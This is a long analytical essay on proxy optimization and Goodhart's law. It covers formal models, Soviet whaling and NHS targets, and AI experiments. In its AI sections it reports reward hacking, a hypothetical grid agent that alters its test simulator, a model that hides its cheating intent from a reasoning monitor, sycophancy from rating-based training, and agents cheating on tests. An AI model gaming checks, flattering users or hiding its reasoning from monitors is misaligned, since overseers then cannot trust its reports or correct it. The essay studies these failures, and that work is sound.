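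The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition for proxy failure.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee a net loss, because an omitted attribute may reach its lowest level before much harm is done. In one of Neth's examples, happiness and beauty compete for resources, the true value is their sum, and the proxy counts only happiness. The optimizer ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but better than starting with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimizing the proxy causes a loss or a gain.

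It is too strong because it excludes every case where harm has a limit. In the 100-unit example, the true value can't fall below zero, so unlimited harm is impossible, but the AI still leaves the actor with almost a third less than it could have had.

Neth suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in any state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. An optimizer that drives all the omitted attributes to their minimums therefore can't reach the best state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

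The 100-unit example meets Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance, because the actor's true value rises from 9.5 to 10. If *m* had started at 14 rather than 10, the starting value would have been just over 10, and the AI would have left the actor slightly worse off. The comparison with doing nothing therefore depends a lot on how many resources were idle. If AI also created new resources, an actor could lose everything unmeasured and still end with more value than it started with. With 400 units, the true value would be 20 if all of them went into *m*, though an even split would give 28.3.

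Neth considers Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. This seems right for things like clean air or trust, but it is an assumption about the world that mathematics can't establish. The theorems also describe only where optimization ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to limit the robot's impact. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in true value. In the 100-unit example, *u* stays at 40, *m* stops at 60 and the actor gets 14.1. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it.

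The second remedy is to update the objective. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, since it could destroy a huge amount of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in its score. The person can do better if the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces unmeasured attributes only when doing so helps raise the measured ones.

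With an efficient robot, the person should choose a proxy made up of whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resource. In the example, this means raising *m* until it reaches 40, when another unit would add as much value in *u* as in *m*. Dividing the last 20 idle units evenly between the two then gives the best possible result. This works only if the person checks often enough for the robot's speed and the robot doesn't interfere with the checks.

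Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under their assumptions, combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy covers the attributes that bring the most and the least value per unit of resource, and the robot leaves all the others unchanged.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth's more modest alternative is to stop whenever the true value starts to fall, look for a better proxy, and begin again. People would then only need to sense whether things are getting better or worse, but a real actor may not be able to do even that. The harm may also appear late or have some other cause.

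All these remedies can sacrifice some measured output. In the model, nobody punishes the person for that, so the person has complete slack, while the boards in Critch's check-ins example had very little.

### An AI that partly shares the goal

In the 100-unit example, the AI cares only about *m*. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) consider an AI that responds partly to its score and partly to what its owner wants. Using Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea, they prove that this AI will still put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. The proof holds for any training method, as long as the AI has limited resources and the evaluation misses something its owner values.

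How much the owner loses depends on a number called the alignment gap. At 0, the AI would follow only its owner's wishes, and at 1 it would follow only its score. The table applies the paper's formula to the division of the 100 units, assuming that *m* has the same value in the score as it does to the owner.

| Alignment gap | *m* | *u* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 14.1 |
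| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

So the distortion is unavoidable but may be very small. With a gap of 0.1, the owner loses less than 0.2 percent of the possible value, even if nobody ever tells the AI to stop.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse as AI systems use more tools, because evaluators also have to check how the tools work together. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Evaluation budgets probably won't grow that fast, so evaluators will check a shrinking share. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion will grow without limit.

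Whether checking a smaller share of qualities increases the owner's loss depends on the alignment gap. Suppose there are many equally valuable qualities, and the value of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. With a gap of 0.5, the owner loses 5 percent of the possible value if evaluators check half the qualities, but only about 0.5 percent if they check one in a hundred, because so few scored qualities can't draw much effort away from the rest. With a gap of 1, where the AI pursues only the score, the loss rises from 29 percent to 90 percent. A lone actor that can measure very little may do well with an AI that largely shares its goals and very badly with one that pursues only the score.

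### When more optimization helps

A proxy can also be harmless because its errors are mild. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a proxy as the true goal plus an error. An optimizer accepts only options whose proxy score is above a threshold, and optimizing harder means raising it. For example, a world government might compare thousands of policing plans and keep only those with the best crime figures.

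If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, raising the proxy score threshold keeps improving the expected result. For example, if the two are independent and the goal's variance is four times the error's, each extra point of proxy score at high thresholds brings about 0.8 points of real improvement. The correlation between score and goal among the remaining options fades to zero, but this does no harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

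The result can be very different if the error has a heavy tail, with enormous errors much more common than on a bell curve. In the heavy-tailed case that Majka and El-Mhamdi work out, options with huge errors also tend to have little true value, so the expected true value falls toward its minimum as the threshold rises. In one version, once the threshold is high enough, raising it tenfold cuts the expected true value to about a hundredth. If a few of the policing plans produce excellent figures by frightening victims into silence, a high enough threshold will leave only those plans.

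Oddly, a somewhat lighter tail makes the true value fall faster in this case. So the outcome depends both on how large the errors can get and on whether the options with the largest errors are the bad ones.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't find the breaking point in advance because they can't write down the true goal, and so can't study the error. They want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. They also consider the harmful case a plausible default, since the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. Their argument supports caution, but ignorance about the error doesn't show that its tail is heavy.

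*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines very capable AI that its designer scores only on outcomes. The paper points out that incompetent AI is fairly safe. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it.

In the main example, an electricity company has an AI agent maintain the software for its grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The score improves while a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. The company could block this trick once it knew about it, but there would be too many others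 to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information the designer must provide to keep such an agent safe. The bound is the product of two numbers. One measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and the other is roughly how many alternatives the agent needs in case its first choices turn out to be impossible. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the software agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

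The bound can be smaller. Suppose the best value is 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and optimizing a random goal gives about 0.01, with some allowance for luck. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the size of a small photo. The designer might need much more than this minimum, but the theorem rules out safety in practice only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or each outcome is much less likely than one in a million to be achievable. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

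Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a designer who can provide very little information has some proxy for which limited optimization improves on the starting point. Developers already limit optimization by ending training early or keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself. The theorem guarantees that a suitable amount of optimization exists but gives no method for finding it.

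### A race with one team

All of these models have a wrong or incomplete objective and no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead presents a model with rivals and no wrong or incomplete objective. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

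A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus a number called enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

A lone team wins however slow it is, so its expected payoff equals its safety level. It therefore chooses the maximum safety level, 1, and the chance of disaster is zero.

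With more teams, each has to weigh safety against its chance of winning. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team chooses a safety level of 1 divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
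|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

This supports the view that competition is the cause, but the result for one team depends on how the model represents safety. In the model, any team can choose the maximum level of safety and always knows its own level. The maximum level removes every risk, including the risk of giving the AI a bad objective.

Suppose instead that nobody knows how to reach a safety level above 0.7. Two teams with an enmity of 1 would still choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster would remain 50 percent. Without a rival, a team would choose the maximum, 0.7, which would lower the chance to 30 percent but not eliminate it. That team might also believe its safety level was 1 when it was 0.7, just as a government might believe inaccurate crime figures.

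### Adding rivals to the 100 units

The resource example can include both causes. Suppose an actor loses its place to a rival if *m* falls below some minimum. A higher minimum means more competitive pressure and less slack for the actor. The table compares an actor that pursues the true value with one that has its AI maximize *m* and never stops it.

| Minimum *m* that rivals allow | True value with the right objective | True value when maximizing *m* |
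|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| 75 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| 90 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Mild competition doesn't hurt the first actor, because it would choose an *m* of 50 anyway. If rivals force *m* higher than that, the actor has to take units away from *u*. When *m* must be at least 90, it gets only 12.6, even though its objective is exactly right. When *m* must be 100, having the right objective doesn't help.

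The last column never changes because rivals in this example prevent an actor from choosing a low *m*, which an AI that maximizes *m* would not choose anyway. Slack gives the actor more options, but the AI still picks the same one.

An actor with the wrong objective can also stop the AI in time. Without rivals, it can stop the AI when the idle units run out and get 14.1. If rivals demand an *m* of 90, it has to let the AI continue to that point and gets 12.6. Having no rivals therefore helps this actor only if it stops the AI in time.

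In this example, the actor can stop the AI anywhere between an *m* of 50 and an *m* of 80 and still get at least about 95 percent of the best possible value. The actor would have much less room for error if value collapsed once the unmeasured good fell below some critical level, as it would with breathable air.

These rivals only demand a high *m*, but real rivals may also reveal mistakes. Suppose rivals demand an *m* of 75 but also make the actor realize what it is losing, so it stops at 75. It gets 13.7, while a lone actor that never realizes this ends up with 10.

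## What happened when planners and governments ran on targets

Some organizations have run on numerical targets for years with little or no market competition. Their records show what people noticed and what they did about it, whereas a modeler can assume that an actor does or doesn't notice what it is losing. In other cases, the amount of competition changed while the organizations stayed much the same. All of these organizations had outside rivals of some kind, so each case requires a judgment about how much those rivals mattered.

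### Soviet factories and whaling fleets

The Soviet Union came closer to being a single producer than any market economy. The state owned every business, and *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) compares the country to one gigantic corporation with whole industries as its departments. A planning committee called Gosplan set production targets for each industry. A factory that made bad products was in no danger of being put out of business by a better one.

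Managers gamed the targets anyway. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes three well-documented problems. First, planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so managers had a reason not to produce too much. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise director would fulfill 105 percent of the plan, "but never 125 per cent." Second, a factory that was beating its target could let its performance slip back. Third, managers neglected whatever the plan didn't measure, especially quality, and poor quality was still a problem under Gorbachev.

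Supervisors' own success depended on the same figures, so they ignored the gaming or even encouraged it. But Bevan and Hood also credit the target system with industrializing a backward economy between the 1930s and the 1960s. At first, more steel and coal may have been much of what the government wanted, which would have made output a reasonable proxy.

*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (2011), by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, gives an unusually detailed record of the industry, based on formerly secret reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. The Soviet Union began whaling in the 1930s with one converted cargo ship. By 1963 it had seven fleets, each with a factory ship for cutting up whales and several smaller catcher boats for hunting them.

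Crews that met their target got a bonus of 25 percent of their salary, and crews that beat it by 20 percent got 60 percent. The planners often set the next target close to what the fleet had just caught. In 1961–62, for example, the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons and caught almost 142,000. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it caught almost 154,000. Nove's wise director would have held back, but the whalers kept going because they earned bonuses by the month, and a good January didn't help them get a bonus in February.

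The main target was the total weight of whales caught. The fisheries ministry used this measure because it worked for fish, which weigh about as much when caught as when sold. But whalers threw away much of each whale. Catchers sometimes towed whales so far that the carcasses were rotten by the time they reached the factory ship. The crew would measure such a carcass, look up its weight in a table and push it overboard, and it still counted toward the target. In 1964 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet beat its target for total weight by 16 percent but produced 19 percent less edible blubber than planned.

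Market competition would probably have reduced this waste, because a company loses money when it throws away a carcass. Japanese factory ships processed their whales far more thoroughly. But Japan and the other whaling nations also hunted whales faster than the animals could reproduce. If a company leaves a whale alive to breed, its rivals may get the benefit.

The Soviet whaling fleets competed for the largest catch. Teams within each fleet also competed, under the official name of "socialistic competition." On the factory ship *Slava*, two teams cut up whales in alternating 12-hour shifts, and the winning team got money and public praise. One March 8, the first team set a record of 25½ whales. The second managed only 24½, after a boat delivered a carcass 20 minutes late. In the ship's second season, a team typically processed 8 to 12 whales per shift, but by the fifth season the two teams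 together could process 48 in a day.

This competition was internal, and it made the teams pursue the proxy more intensely. But the state had set up the contests and could have given the prize to the team that wasted the least meat.

### What Moscow knew

The officials in charge had plenty of warning. Biologists worked on nearly every factory ship and recorded details of the whales caught. In 1967 the scientists on two North Pacific fleets reported that whale numbers had fallen so sharply in three years that the industry was already having to cut its targets. They said undersized whales made up 72 percent of one fleet's catch and 86 percent of the other's. The government classified such reports as secret, and planners usually ignored the scientists' advice.

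Each factory ship also carried an inspector to enforce international whaling rules. The inspector worked for the same ministry as the whalers and received the same bonuses. One inspector described the job in a report as both helping to fulfill the plan and reducing violations. In 1968 inspectors on one fleet recorded 869 illegal catches but issued only 91 fines.

Inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet tried harder to enforce the rules that year. They punished violations early in the season, and the fleet reached only 57.9 percent of its monthly target. The ministry then told them to work with the captains to make sure the fleet fulfilled the plan. At another point, Moscow sent two telegrams that arrived at the same time. In one it objected to the hunting of undersized whales, and in the other it suggested adding 12,000 tons to the target. When the inspectors threatened the captains with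 penalties, the captains tried to avoid nursing mothers and caught nothing for three days. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, whenever officials had to choose between the plan and the rules, they seem always to have chosen the plan.

By their estimate, the Soviet Union killed 534,119 whales and didn't report 178,726 of them. The table shows some of the largest differences. The fleets reported more fin whales than they caught, apparently to make their totals look credible, since the rules allowed them to hunt fin whales.

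| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Whether this was proxy failure depends on whose standards apply. The ministry was officially required to protect the stocks it exploited, and it ended up with almost no whales to hunt in areas that had once been rich in them. It failed badly by that standard because the state rewarded its officials for something else, and even the measured output eventually fell. But a captain or an official who wanted a bonus and a promotion that year often got both.

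It is harder to tell how much outside rivals contributed. For years the whaling nations shared a single catch limit in the Antarctic, so each fleet had to kill as many whales as it could before the others used up the limit. Members of the International Whaling Commission, which set the limit, called this the "Whaling Olympics." Soviet officials told anyone who asked about the illegal catches that a capitalist fleet would kill the whales anyway. The Soviet government also built the two largest factory ships in the world, partly to show that communism was superior.

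Soviet catches of right whales help separate the effect of competition from the effect of planned targets. International rules protected right whales completely, so a Soviet fleet that left them alone had little reason to think a rival would take them. But in September 1967 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet killed 126 of them off Sakhalin Island. It had missed its August target, and Moscow wanted a larger catch for the 50th anniversary of the October Revolution. Soviet whalers probably also killed most of the right whales left in the eastern North Pacific, where a 2011 estimate put the population at 30. The planned targets seem enough to explain these catches, though rivalry with the West may have helped make the targets so ambitious.

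Outside rivals also helped end the killing. In 1954 Norway proposed putting international observers on factory ships, but the Soviet Union helped delay this until 1972. Large-scale illegal whaling stopped when the observers arrived, though some fleets continued to falsify data for a few years. A world government would have had no foreign observers on its ships. But foreign governments took 18 years to agree on observers, even though many people at the Commission knew the Soviet fleets were breaking the rules.

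### English hospitals under targets

In the early 2000s the British government tried something similar, though much milder, in the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). Patients often waited more than a year for surgery. The government ordered English hospitals to cut the longest waits from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months by the end of 2005. It published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital, gave more freedom to managers who did well, and could fire those who did badly. Critics called this "targets and terror." Hospitals were discouraged from competing at the time, so the pressure came mainly from the government.

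The official figures improved. In 2002, 23 percent of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for a planned admission, compared with 16 percent of patients on the list in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, neither of which had adopted the English system.

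Bevan and Hood collected evidence that some of the improvement wasn't real. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some had a suspicious spike in responses recorded just below the eight-minute target. Some hospitals made emergency patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of entering. Others put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients were out within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they were.

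The government set a target for new eye appointments but not for follow-up appointments, so a large hospital met the target by canceling and delaying follow-ups. According to the hospital's records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

Bevan and Hood found gaming at 7 to 33 percent of organizations, depending on the study. They couldn't tell how much of the overall improvement came from gaming, because nobody systematically audited the figures. They suspected that the government preferred not to check, since it wanted good results as much as the hospitals did. Soviet supervisors had the same motive for not checking.

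### The comparison with Scotland

Scotland had the same kind of health service but didn't adopt the English targets, so it shows roughly what might have happened without them. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared how waits changed in each country. In a made-up example, if the share of patients waiting over six months falls from 30 to 24 percent in England and rises from 20 to 21 percent in Scotland, the estimated effect of the targets is a reduction of seven percentage points. This method assumes that waits in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the targets, and they did follow similar trends before the policy.

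Waits really did fall. The researchers estimate that the targets reduced the proportion of patients waiting over six months by about 20 percent, over nine months by 35 percent, and over a year by 60 percent. Some of the data came from the records of patients admitted to hospital, which governments didn't use to judge whether hospitals had met their targets. The result held up when the researchers allowed for differences in health spending, staffing and death rates.

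Scotland also shows that figures can be misleading even without terror. In December 2002 about 109,000 people there were waiting for treatment, but the published figures left out 28 percent of them, including people who had postponed treatment and people with low-priority conditions. Scotland met its 12-month guarantee according to the published figures, but would have missed it if it had counted patients the way England did.

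In a second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked for damage to care that the targets didn't cover. They estimated that the average wait fell by 13 days, and found no sign that hospitals treated fewer emergency patients or moved patients up the list just to meet the target. The quality of care didn't appear to fall, and by some measures it improved. Some hospitals manipulated their lists by suspending or removing patients, but the researchers concluded from their quality measures that this hadn't harmed patients' health.

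This is good evidence against a large loss, but it can't rule out smaller ones. The researchers could examine care that had no government target, but only if someone had measured it. Delayed eye appointments at one hospital would hardly affect national statistics on deaths or lengths of stay. So the policy could have done more good than harm overall, even though 25 patients lost their sight.

The four-hour target for emergency departments is an even clearer example of a proxy that distorted behavior and still did good. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied visits to English hospitals between 2011 and 2013. A very large number of patients left the emergency department just before the four-hour mark. The researchers estimated how long those patients would have stayed without the target and examined whether the hurry had changed their treatment.

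The target shortened waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors ordered more tests, and they admitted some patients mainly to meet the target, which raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. But deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among affected patients. The researchers think the shorter waits saved these lives, because the reduction in deaths varied with how much the target shortened waits and not with how many extra patients doctors admitted.

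In the 100-unit example, the true value rises for a long time before it falls, and the NHS may still have been in the rising part during these years. Waits had been far too long, so reducing them helped patients even when hospitals did it clumsily. Nobody knows what would have happened if the government had kept tightening the targets to two hours, then one hour, then ten minutes.

Bevan and Hood thought a government could keep its targets and reduce gaming by auditing the figures, inspecting at random, and keeping some details of how it measures performance secret until afterward. A single actor could do all of this, but it would have to want to know when its own policy was working less well than its figures suggested.

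### When hospitals competed

The NHS tried competition before it tried targets. In 1991 the government created an internal market, in which hospitals competed for contracts from the public bodies that bought care. The government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and a new government discouraged it after 1997.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, used these changes to compare hospitals that faced different amounts of competition. The 2003 version measured competition by how many other hospitals were within a 30-minute drive. The researchers measured quality by the death rate among heart-attack patients. Heart attacks are emergencies, so patients have little chance to choose a hospital, and buyers in the 1990s had little information about which hospitals treated heart attacks well.

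Competition between hospitals reduced waiting times but raised heart-attack deaths. The hospitals competed mainly on price, and the researchers concluded that those with more rivals cut back on quality that buyers couldn't see. This closely resembles what Alexander and Dafoe describe.

The government brought competition back in the 2000s with different rules. Patients could choose their hospital, and the government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals couldn't compete on price. This time competition seems to have saved lives. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper et al., 2011) found that after the 2006 reforms, heart-attack deaths fell faster in places with more competition. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) also found that patients were less likely to die where hospitals had more competition. Patients in those places also went home sooner,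 and their treatment didn't cost any more.

So adding rivals had opposite effects on deaths in the same health service, probably because hospitals competed in different ways. When a hospital could compete by cutting its price, it had a reason to save money on care that nobody was checking. When prices were fixed, it had to attract patients in some other way, and better care was one of the few ways left.

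Fixed prices help only if customers want the right thing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State, where the rules limited what stations could charge. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers want a certificate, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in choosing the station. A state monopoly on testing would remove this reason for leniency, though its inspectors might have others, such as bribes.

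### What follows for the four positions

The NHS provides a rough test of what happens when rivals are removed. Hospitals had strong reasons to reduce waits both in the 1990s, when they competed, and in the early 2000s, when they mostly didn't, and waits fell in both periods. Competition raised heart-attack deaths in the first period, but Propper and colleagues found no general loss of quality from the targets in the second. This result fits the view that competition is to blame for such losses.

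But the two periods differed in other ways. In the 1990s hospitals were under pressure to cut prices, while in the 2000s the government was spending more on health, which made it easier to shorten waits without neglecting other patients. The targets also put pressure on managers without competition between hospitals. A manager who could lose her job over a waiting list had little slack, even though her hospital was in no danger of closing. The government had more slack and used some of it to pay for a real improvement.

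Soviet whaling supports the view that the objective itself causes the harm. No competing company or rival nation forced the fleets to count rotten carcasses or kill protected right whales. The planners could have changed the target and had reports explaining why they should. But competition also did harm in whaling, since other nations devastated whale populations too, partly by racing each other for the catch.

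The hospital market fits the view that the two causes work together, because a badly chosen measure made competition more dangerous and a change in the rules made it useful. Fixing the price wasn't enough in emissions testing.

These cases also give some support to the view that a single actor would do worse. In England, auditors, patient surveys and a parliamentary committee exposed the gaming within a few years. The full extent of Soviet whaling became public only in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the English critics were independent people and institutions within the country, and they exposed the problem faster than foreign rivals did. A world government could also have auditors and a parliament if it were willing to tolerate them.

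None of these organizations was a singleton. The Soviet Union was in the Cold War, and British ministers had to win elections against an opposition that talked constantly about waiting lists. The cases also aren't a random sample, because researchers study scandals and famous policies and can't study losses that nobody discovered.

The biggest difference from advanced AI is that people were doing the optimizing. Ambulance managers had to think up their own tricks and alter the records by hand, and most services apparently didn't. Many doctors and nurses cared about their patients regardless of the target. In Wang and Huang's model, they would be like an AI with a small alignment gap, whose owner loses very little. An AI trained only to get patients out within four hours would have no such concern for them, and it could try many more ways of meeting the target.

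## What experiments on AI systems show

Researchers can rerun an AI task with a different objective or amount of pressure, which historians cannot do with whaling. El and Zou (2025) named their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, after Alexander's essay, and they present its experiment as evidence that AI becomes less honest and less safe when it competes for an audience.

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had each write sales pitches, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about the news. To train a model for sales, they had it write two pitches for each of about a thousand products. Another AI played 20 customers with different personalities, who said which pitch they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers'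 comments. A stronger AI then checked the trained model's messages for false or harmful content.

The training produced modest gains. In the version with comments, the trained Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's in about 57.5 percent of comparisons. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

The trained models also made more false claims. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6 percent, but from a very low level. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with comments.

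| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

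Most of the increases are smaller than two percentage points, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell even though the posts became more popular. Still, the two models got worse in nine of the ten comparisons after one pass through the training examples.

It is less clear that competition contributed to the result. Both pitches in each training example come from the same model, so there is no rival seller. A world government that wanted popular announcements could train its AI the same way, by writing two drafts, asking 20 citizens which they liked better and training the AI on the winner. El and Zou use a second model only after training, when they compare the trained model with the untrained one to see whether the training worked.

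The experiment also has no version without competition, so it can't show how much competition adds to the harm. It does show that training an AI for approval can make it less truthful, which is evidence about the effects of that objective. Competition might explain why a company would choose it.

Not all of the harm is proxy failure either. In one example, the trained model claims that a watch case is made of silicone, though the product description doesn't mention silicone. The customer is worse off, but a seller who only wants sales may be happy. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, however, so the false claims did go against what the people in charge had asked for.

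### Training with no rival

Other experiments don't involve rivals. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second AI that predicts which answers people would prefer, because asking people about every answer would take too long. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimizes this proxy too hard. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its judgments, just as reward models are normally trained on human judgments. The language model then optimized the second model's score. The gold-standard score rose at first, then leveled off and fell as the language model moved further from its original behavior, much like the true value in the 100-unit example.

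This happened both when they trained the language model for a higher score and when they had it write many answers and kept the one with the best score. A larger language model gave better answers overall, but the gap between the two scores was about as big as with a smaller one.

Later work found the same pattern with newer training methods, including some that don't use a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can slow the decline by repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback, but they gain less each time. This resembles Christiano's stories, in which people keep improving a measurement and the machines learn to satisfy each new version.

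An actor without rivals would have more time to collect feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, suggest that the extra feedback would help only a little. They repeated the 2022 experiment with a much larger gold-standard model and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The maximum real improvement from *M* comparisons grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *M*, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41 percent. Developers also have to stop the optimization at the right point, and more data lets them go only slightly further.

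Optimizing a proxy can also fail to help without doing visible damage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model with a score based on surface features of its answers. The model pushed these features so far that its answers reached the length limit. The score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of what the researchers wanted stayed near zero. By that measure, the training neither helped nor did harm, but an owner who saw only the proxy score would have thought it was going very well.

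Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. OpenAI updated the model behind it, GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the test results were good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

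OpenAI withdrew the update, so this was a failure by its own standards. Users had given higher ratings to answers that OpenAI didn't want to give them when it looked at the whole result.

Trying to correct a model can create another bad proxy. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's reasoning to catch cheating on programming tasks. When they made the monitor's judgment part of the training reward and optimized heavily for it, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent.

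Learning to cheat on a proxy can also lead to other misbehavior. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage work, neither of which the training had directly rewarded. A bad objective can therefore do more damage than the theorems about proxies suggest, because those theorems assume the AI pursues only its score.

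OpenAI and Anthropic both have rivals, and OpenAI might have listened to its testers if it hadn't been competing for users. But competition doesn't explain why the ratings rewarded flattery. A monopoly that trained its chatbot on the same ratings would also have taught it that people like praise.

### Cheating among teammates

A single actor would probably use thousands of AI agents that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this can cause trouble even if the agents aren't competing. The study includes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model.

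Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for checking its answer was wrong, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report that the task was impossible. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time.

In teams of 4 and 16, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given this sentence, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents when it was left out. So the first-round cheating came from telling the agents what the proxy was, not from putting them in a team.

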